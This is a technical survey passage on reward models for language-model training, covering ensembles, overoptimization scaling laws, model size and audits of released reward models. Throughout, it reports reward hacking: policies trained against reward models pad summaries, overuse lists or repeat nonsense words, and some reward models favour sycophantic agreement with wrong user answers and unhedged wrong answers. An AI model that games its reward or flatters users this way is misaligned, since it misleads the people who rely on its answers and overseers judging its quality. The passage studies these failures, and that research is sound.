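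"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. Each pretrained model was then fine-tuned five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On data similar to their training data, these 25 models were nearly equal in accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

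The models disagreed much more under optimization. The team used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and had the others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model rated the chosen responses higher than models from other runs did, and the difference persisted at larger sizes. Two models from different runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one model reduced agreement further, especially between models from different runs.

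These results suggest that preference data leaves much of a reward model's behavior undetermined and that pretraining fills in the rest. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again with a new seed changes little of this. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has error variance

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Five members reduce the variance only to 0.84v when ρ = 0.8, and to 0.52v when ρ = 0.4. Adding more members can't reduce it below ρv.

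Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. They used a larger T5 reward model to judge whether the selected Reddit summaries were better than the unoptimized policy's. For the largest reward models they compared, the selected summaries won 90.0% of the time when rewards were averaged over different pretraining runs, 87.3% when averaged within one run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge had trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Google's PaLM 2, which had not trained on that data, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. Separate pretraining significantly improved PaLM 2's ratings of best-of-N summaries, but not its ratings of best-of-N assistant responses. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed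 more reward hacking than the T5 judge's did.

Each ensemble member's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, which complicates combining their scores. Suppose one member scores two responses 10 and 9, and another scores them 0 and 2. Taking the minimum gives 0 and 2, so the first member has no influence, only because its scores are higher overall. Averaging avoids this problem because a higher zero point raises both averages equally. To make minimums and medians meaningful, the team added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair near zero.

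Even ensembles with separate pretraining failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, but roughly 50% of responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so for these features ρ is close to 1 and averaging has almost no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

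Other researchers have reduced the computation that ensembles need, by training small LoRA additions to one backbone or by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the ensemble members in this work have the same pretraining, so they can still share errors that come from it.

The ensembles Yang and colleagues compared with the GRM also had a common starting point. Averaging the scores of three reward models gave better results than a single model on every test in the table above, and with 400,000 pairs it slightly beat the GRM on MT-Bench. Under optimization, the ensembles were more robust than a single model but less robust than the GRM. In examples the team published, a policy trained with PPO against the lowest of the three scores answered a question about flying a kite by repeating the same nonsense words. Using the lowest score is meant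 to be cautious, since a response then needs a high score from all three models to earn a high reward.

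## Experiments on reward model size under optimization

The text loss and the ensembles made reward models harder to exploit without enlarging any single network. Using a bigger network is the more obvious remedy. Stiennon and colleagues found that larger reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons, but those comparisons don't cover the unusual text a policy writes once it trains against the reward model's score.

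### The gold-reward method

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because every reward model size needs new judgments at many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a gold reward model, the method Yang and colleagues later used to test the GRM. The gold model labels the training data for smaller proxy reward models, then scores the responses of a policy optimized against one of these proxies.

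The gold model can easily score any number of responses, so researchers can track the gold score as optimization increases while varying only the proxy's size. But the method measures how well a small network imitates a larger one, so the gold model's mistakes count as quality.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows such a mistake. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 30,000, the proxy ranked a description of a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55, though most people would choose the sponge. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, GPT-3 with a scalar head, so a larger proxy may do better partly because it resembles the gold model more closely.

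### Formulas for the gold score

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of proxy size by keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and training every proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They used KL divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from the starting policy. This divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and for best-of-N it is approximately log N − (N − 1)/N.

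With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α sets the initial benefit of optimization, and β sets how quickly that benefit wears off. Both are fitted and depend on the proxy and the optimization method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

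The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a score of β·e^(α/β − 1). The table uses made-up coefficients to show the effect of cutting β by a fifth.

| Method | α | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
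| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

For best-of-N, the peak moves from about 150 samples to about 1,400 and rises by a quarter. A slightly more robust proxy can therefore allow much more optimization, even if final quality improves only modestly.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β under both methods, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so almost all of the larger proxies' advantage came from their smaller β. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, also predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000.

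Gao and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how the proxy fails on unfamiliar text. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would partly select for noise but never lower the gold score. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the gold score. The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. On this interpretation, larger proxies extrapolate better.

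### Policy size and the amount of data

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner.

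The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to pass this threshold. With more data, larger proxies generally improved faster. Repeating the same data didn't help. Averaged over proxy sizes, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

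The team also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether that loss came from size or from data, and found weak evidence for this. If this is true, a larger backbone is useful mainly because it learns more from the same comparisons, and a smaller one could match it with more data.

### A law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold score grows in proportion to

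√min(log M, K).

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the limit on the optimized policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. More optimization helps while K is smaller than log M. Beyond that point, the proxy has too little data to guide further optimization.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The best of m such responses is about σ√(2 log m) above average. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the labels can't identify anything better than the best of those. A separate argument limits the gain from a KL budget of K to σ√(2K). Together these give an upper bound of

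σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to every policy, however it uses the labels, so reward model size doesn't appear in it.

However, the independence assumption leaves out generalization, the main thing that size could improve. In the simplified model, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, while a real reward model is useful because it generalizes to responses nobody has labeled. The theorem therefore suggests a formula to test but doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

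Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies, each with a linear head on the last token. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N. They also tried exponential tilting, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting the sampled responses in proportion to e raised to a multiple of the proxy score. In a noisy version of the experiment, randomness in the labeling reversed about a third of the labels.

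The table shows how much of the variation in peak gain a straight line in √log M explained (R²).

| Proxy size | Best-of-N | Tilting | Best-of-N, noisy labels | Tilting, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | 0.972 | 0.970 | Not tested | Not tested |

The same form fits at all three sizes, so size seems to change only the line's intercept and slope. In Gao and colleagues' results, size likewise changes α and β but not the formulas. R² doesn't measure how high the line is, so the similar values in the table don't mean that the three proxies were equally good.

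The evidence for the square root is weaker than the R² values suggest. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M without the square root fits about as well (R² = 0.990), and with noisy labels it fits slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, a range so narrow that the two curves have almost the same shape. With clean labels, the square root does fit better for the two larger proxies.

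The experiment also tests the role of M much better than it tests the minimum in the formula. The largest N corresponds to K ≈ 8.0, and log M reaches that value at about 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the formula implies that gains should stop growing there, but they kept growing up to 300,000. This could happen if p is about 1% or less, or if the constants on the two terms differ. A team planning a training run therefore can't use the formula to set K without first measuring those constants.

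### Length in directly aligned models

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same effect in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. These methods have no separate reward model, so using a larger network increases the size of both the policy and the implicit reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's.

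Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the curves well. The smallest model moved furthest under the same settings and began to worsen almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from each trained model and fitted

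log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = γ·(length of y) + error.

Length explained much more of the variation in implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more when the KL budget was tighter. The team hypothesizes that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, falls back on simple features such as length. These results are R² values, which measure how closely the reward follows length but not how much each additional token changes it. Because the same network writes and scores the summaries, the experiment can't distinguish a reward that relies on length from a policy that has learned to write at certain lengths.

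### Accuracy across sizes with the same data

Released reward models often differ in data and pretraining as well as size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in the InternLM2 and Skywork series, reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed ones with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own reward models, which reason in writing before judging, improved steadily as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

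Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where they trained seven ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs. The last column shows the average score across seven benchmarks.

| Backbone | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 61.3% | 70.9% |
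| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 68.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 85.8% |

Within Qwen3, accuracy on Easy pairs hardly changed with size, while accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 15.3 points. Larger models therefore improved mostly at choosing a correct answer over a more elaborate wrong one. On RewardBench 2, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the factuality score by 21.6 points but the mathematics score by only 5.4. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on the benchmark correlate highly with downstream performance, which makes the improvement more relevant to training.

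Pretraining mattered as much as size. With the same preference data, Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-8B by 16.4 points on Hard, slightly more than Qwen3 gained from a thirteenfold increase in size. The large jump from the 3-billion to the 8-billion Llama model may not be due to size alone, since the two backbones come from different releases.

Preference data mattered even more. The team's older reward model on Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.3% on Hard, 37.2 points below the new one on the same backbone. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model, although it scored 8.2 points lower on RewardBench 2. More data wasn't enough by itself, since in an earlier version of the project, a model trained with 12 million added unchecked pairs did no better than the one trained on the small initial dataset.

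Best-of-N selection on five tasks with checkable answers was the closest these models came to a test under optimization. Accuracy kept rising with N for every model on every task, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Even the smallest model was useful in this range, though selecting from a fixed policy's responses is a milder test than training a policy.

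A larger backbone may also not help when data is limited. In the pooling comparisons by Miao and colleagues, the last-token model did no better on RM-Bench with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen3-4B, and AdaJudge on the smaller backbone beat both. For reward models that score generated video, *SoliReward* (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 5 points on unfamiliar data from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but diminishing returns at 14 billion. The average score gap between good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data, which the paper suggests may be due to overfitting.

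### Which tests improve with size

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network StackExchange, using votes as preferences. The effect of size depended on the test:

- On responses with planted errors, or that were well written but off topic, more training data lowered the loss at every size.
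- On six tests with checkable answers, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them.
- On human and AI preferences, more training data didn't lower the loss at any size.

The third result may partly reflect a conflict over style. Early in training, all the models relied too much on length. They were right about 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter, and most later progress came from cases where it was shorter. The correlation between a model's choices and length fell with both model size and training data, though it stayed above the correlation in the human votes.

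Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses. The responses chosen by the 72-billion-parameter model were shorter than those chosen by the 7-billion-parameter model and scored clearly better on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, where the AI judge tends to favor longer responses, the difference was clear only after correcting for length. This fits the length result from Rafailov and colleagues. Here both reward models were used with the same policy, so the difference must come from the reward model.

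### Judges larger than the policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the effect of reward model size while a policy was training. Their reward models are judges with no score head, which read two stories and write which is better, either immediately or after written reasoning. The policy repeatedly writes new pairs of stories and trains on the judge's choices with DPO. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold judge, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on its labels.

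With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answer immediately, the gold Elo rating, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. The 163-point gap between the smallest and largest judges means that the gold judge would prefer the story from the policy trained with the largest about 72% of the time. It can therefore be worth using a judge larger than the policy. With judges that reason first, the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion one (1,488 against 1,437).

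Accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict these outcomes well. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet they produced the lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one reasoning judge, a policy trained against an earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy was also better than one trained against a later checkpoint with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the cause isn't clear.

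The gold judge's ratings are also a doubtful measure of good writing. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an immediate-answer judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge answers immediately and belongs to the same model family, so some of the measured advantage may come from shared preferences. Raychev and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

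### Whether size adds expressible judgments

A larger network can in principle express more scoring functions. A reward model with 0.6 billion 16-bit weights can store at most 9.6 billion bits, which limits how many facts it can check claims against. Increasing the model's size can therefore remove some representational limits, but no backbone can represent a cycle of preferences with one score per response.

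Most of the measured gains seem to come from easier learning. The two Skywork reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, but better data raised Hard accuracy from 49.3% to 86.5%, so an 8-billion-parameter network could evidently already represent those judgments.

The pattern may be different for knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on three public preference datasets as a baseline for their forum-trained models. The table shows the baseline models' accuracy at choosing correct answers, corrected for length and formatting, for the smallest and largest of these datasets.

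| Preference data | Knowledge: 7B / 72B | Mathematics: 7B / 72B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 63.6% / 70.2% | 71.0% / 69.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.0% / 79.0% | 79.0% / 79.4% |

In mathematics, the choice of dataset mattered far more than model size, which had almost no effect. On knowledge questions, the 72-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 pairs beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000. A reward model learns few facts from preference pairs, so most of its knowledge must come from pretraining, and larger models usually retain more of it. The smaller model may still have the capacity to store the facts these questions need. Training it directly on those facts and then repeating the preference training would show whether it lacked capacity or only knowledge.

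## Audits of released reward models for length, order and wording effects

An audit varies one feature of a finished reward model's input and measures how the score changes. It can show that a model penalizes hedging, for example, but the cause could be the readout, the data or the pretraining. Released models differ in backbone, preference data and training recipe, so audits provide evidence about architecture mainly when two of the models share most of their other parts.

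### Measuring the effect of one change

*DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a way to make reward models less dependent on surface features, gives formulas for this kind of test. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, a margin of 1.5. An auditor removes the headings and bold text from the chosen response but keeps its content, and the new version scores 0.3, which makes the margin −0.2. The auditor records the size of the change, 1.7, and a preference flip, since the margin is now negative. Because the prompt and the rejected response stay fixed, the change in margin equals the difference between the two versions' scores.

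The flip count includes pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the edit, so it is hard to interpret without the original error rate. Score scales also differ between models, so raw score changes are hard to compare. The main difficulty is changing only one feature, because a longer version of an answer usually explains more and a shorter one may drop something useful.

### Length in five reward models

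*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for five biases. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but have different backbones. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), uses the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as one of the Skywork models. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, which uses bidirectional attention.

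The length test used grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

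| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and favored the correct solution only when it was longer. The four newer models instead lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was made verbose. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected. The rewriting may also have made some solutions worse. The team checked the original answers but doesn't describe checking the rewrites.

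Of the two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, AllenAI's lost 25.0 points and Skywork's lost 7.5. The three Skywork models, each built on a different backbone, lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points. In this small sample, the training recipe seems to matter more than the backbone.

The direction of the bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, where the team pooled responses to many prompts, all five models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Among 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlations were only −0.06 to 0.17. Part of the pooled correlation must therefore come from differences between prompts. Some of the rest is legitimate, because longer responses can contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution*, citing other work, reports that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond about 100 tokens. The concise solutions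 in the GSM8K test were already longer than that.

### Hedging and the user's opinion

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should prefer the direct answer when it is correct and the hedged one when it is wrong. Five models tested on four datasets preferred the direct version of a wrong answer in 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. Hedging also put correct answers at a large disadvantage. On GSM8K, the Skywork Llama model preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

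To test for sycophancy, the team added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so that lack of knowledge couldn't explain why it favored a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, before / after correction | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
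|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 / −3.6 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 / −1.5 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.1 / 1.8 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 / 0.5 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 / 0.8 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa favored answers that agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The AllenAI model favored answers that agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the Skywork model with the same backbone did, which again suggests that the difference comes from training. Within the Skywork family, the larger Qwen model was much less sycophantic than the smaller one.

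### What "answer order" means

Fein and colleagues report a position bias that concerns the order of answer options within the prompt, not the order of candidate responses or of sentences within a response. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists options A to D, and the response names a letter and repeats that option's text. The team moved the correct option through all four positions and recorded accuracy at each.

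On GSM8K questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was only 0.8 to 5.3 points for the newer models. Since the response includes a letter, a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first place. A second version avoids this by listing the options in a sentence and giving only the answer's text as the response, but the bias remained. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first, with a gap of 24.3 points for the Skywork Llama model on GSM8K.

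Scoring each response in a separate pass keeps the order of the candidates from affecting the ranking, but the order of a list in the prompt can still affect the scores, because a response's hidden states can depend on everything in the prompt.

### Similarity to one model's style

The fifth test checked whether responses earn higher rewards the more they resemble a particular language model's writing. For each of ten language models, the team computed how probable each response was under that model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. They correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 responses to real user prompts.

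The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but it was stronger for some models. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to responses that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with Qwen3-0.6B itself, so the pattern doesn't seem to be a preference for a reward model's own backbone. The test didn't control for quality, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply assign higher probability to better responses.

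### What a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction from the final hidden state, or several directions for position bias. For length, they averaged the final states of the verbose solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is a response's final state, the corrected state is

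h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength and is normally 1. With a linear head, the corrected score is

w·h′ + b = [w − α(w·p)p]·h + b.

The correction is therefore equivalent to giving the same backbone a different weight vector. Where it works, the original architecture could already represent the better ranking, and the bias came from the head and backbone weights learned in training.

For hedging, the correction nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty in every model, and the scores began to reflect whether the model could answer correctly. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model almost always scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer higher than the hedged version, whether or not it got the question right. Afterward, it did so 65.4% of the time on questions it got right and 33.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. The final state evidently already carried some information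 about the model's uncertainty, which the original head had overridden.

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions in all five models, though only slightly in the Skywork Llama model. Position bias fell sharply in DeBERTa, from 27.7 to 4.3 points on GSM8K, but much less or not at all in the newer models.

A related test measured whether the reward model prefers a "high confidence" label on answers it gets right and a "low confidence" label on the others. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen3-8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model, so the strength of the removal has to be tuned for each model.

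The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. In the Skywork Qwen3-8B model on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model couldn't answer alone, it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model on GSM8K, it increased agreement with wrong suggestions. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals. They put style in the same category of complex biases because many features of a text contribute to it.

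To support the distinction between simple and complex biases, the team trained a classifier to detect each bias in the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length in the AllenAI model, the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.996 to 0.509. Sycophancy was hard to detect even with the first classifier. But removing one direction also lowered the AUC for style from 0.850 to 0.534 in the smallest Skywork model, much as it did for the supposedly simple biases. The evidence that style is encoded in a fundamentally different way from simple biases is therefore weaker than the evidence that sycophancy is.

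The length, position and uncertainty corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, with directions refitted to that kind of prompt and results adjusted for length, responses chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the original for four of the five models. The exception was the corrected AllenAI model, which had a win rate of only 46.2%. The team didn't train a policy against any corrected model, which would be a harder test.

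### Removing or swapping the question

The final hidden state can depend on the whole input, but an audit can check which parts affect the score. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted or replaced parts of the input to four reward models for mathematics. Three are process reward models, for which they used the score at the final step, and the fourth is an outcome reward model.

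Removing the question generally changed the score least. Removing everything but the final answer changed it most, and removing the last half of the solution steps often changed it more than removing the first half. In a separate comparison of changes to the question, replacing its numbers with random ones had a large effect, especially on GSM8K, and pairing the solution with a different question had a moderate effect.

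The team then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection and graded the complete version of each solution the reward model picked. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The first two rows use solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy, with N = 16. The last two use solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy, with N = 8.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | No first half | No last half | Wrong question |
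|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Skywork process, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama process, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is coherent and only slightly on the problem it is supposed to solve. Their wrong-question results are evidence against the second claim. With the Llama models, a wrong question made selection worse than no selection, so the question clearly affects the score and can outweigh the steps. Deleting the question probably has little effect because solutions tend to restate it. A solution that begins "Janet has 16 eggs and eats 3" still contains most of the problem when the question is deleted, but contradicts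 the prompt when a different question is put in its place.

For the Llama models, deleting the question also removed about 29% of the outcome model's gain from selection and 23% of the process model's. The Qwen results are less informative because selection adds only two or three points there, even with the full input.

In three of the four rows, removing the last half of the solution hurt more than removing the first half. Miao and colleagues' account of last-token pooling would predict this, but the last half of a mathematical solution also contains the result, so removing it would hurt a mean-pooled model too. Truncated solutions are also unusual inputs, particularly for the outcome model. Moving the same error from an early step to a late one would separate the effect of the evidence's position from that of its importance.

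### Scores for every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten released reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on its backbone. Because each answer is a single token, evidence can't be spread through the response, so pooling is unlikely to explain differences between the models.

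The models' word rankings differed considerably. Among the released GRMs, which keep a language-modeling head, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma version ranked "LOVE" and "felicity" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. It also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest listed score, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety data. If so, the reward model has learned to penalize the word itself, even in answer to a harmless question.

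The team also asked about the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both, so the ranking for "worst" wasn't simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". The scores for the "best" and "greatest" questions also made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues point out that this could be a problem for safety training, which needs fine distinctions among bad responses.

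The reward models tended to score more common words higher. For the question about the "best" thing, this effect was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after controlling for how positive each word is. For the "worst" thing, it was significant in eight models with the same control. Part of the apparent frequency bias therefore comes from common words being more positive, at least for the "best" question. The rest may be inherited from pretraining.

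The team tested how well shared backbone, developer, size and benchmark rank explained the similarity between reward models' rankings. Benchmark rank explained most of it, and backbone added a little. The backbone effect fits the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models inherit tendencies from pretraining. However, ten models are a small sample for separating four overlapping factors.

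Rounding also affects the published scores. For the Gemma-based GRM, every listed score above 4 is a multiple of 1/32, the spacing of bf16 numbers in that range. "Love" scores 4.281 with or without a leading space, and six of the lowest-scoring tokens listed tie at −9.5.

### Where in the network the score forms

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the reward head to earlier layers to see where a preference appears. If h^(ℓ) is the state at the final token after layer ℓ, the early score is w·h^(ℓ) + b. Nadaf ran this on about 695 response pairs and recorded the depth at which the score gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In an older Skywork model with 32 layers, this happened about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which has 19 heads for different qualities and a gate that weights them by prompt, it happened between 64% and 78% of the way through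 and varied much more from pair to pair.

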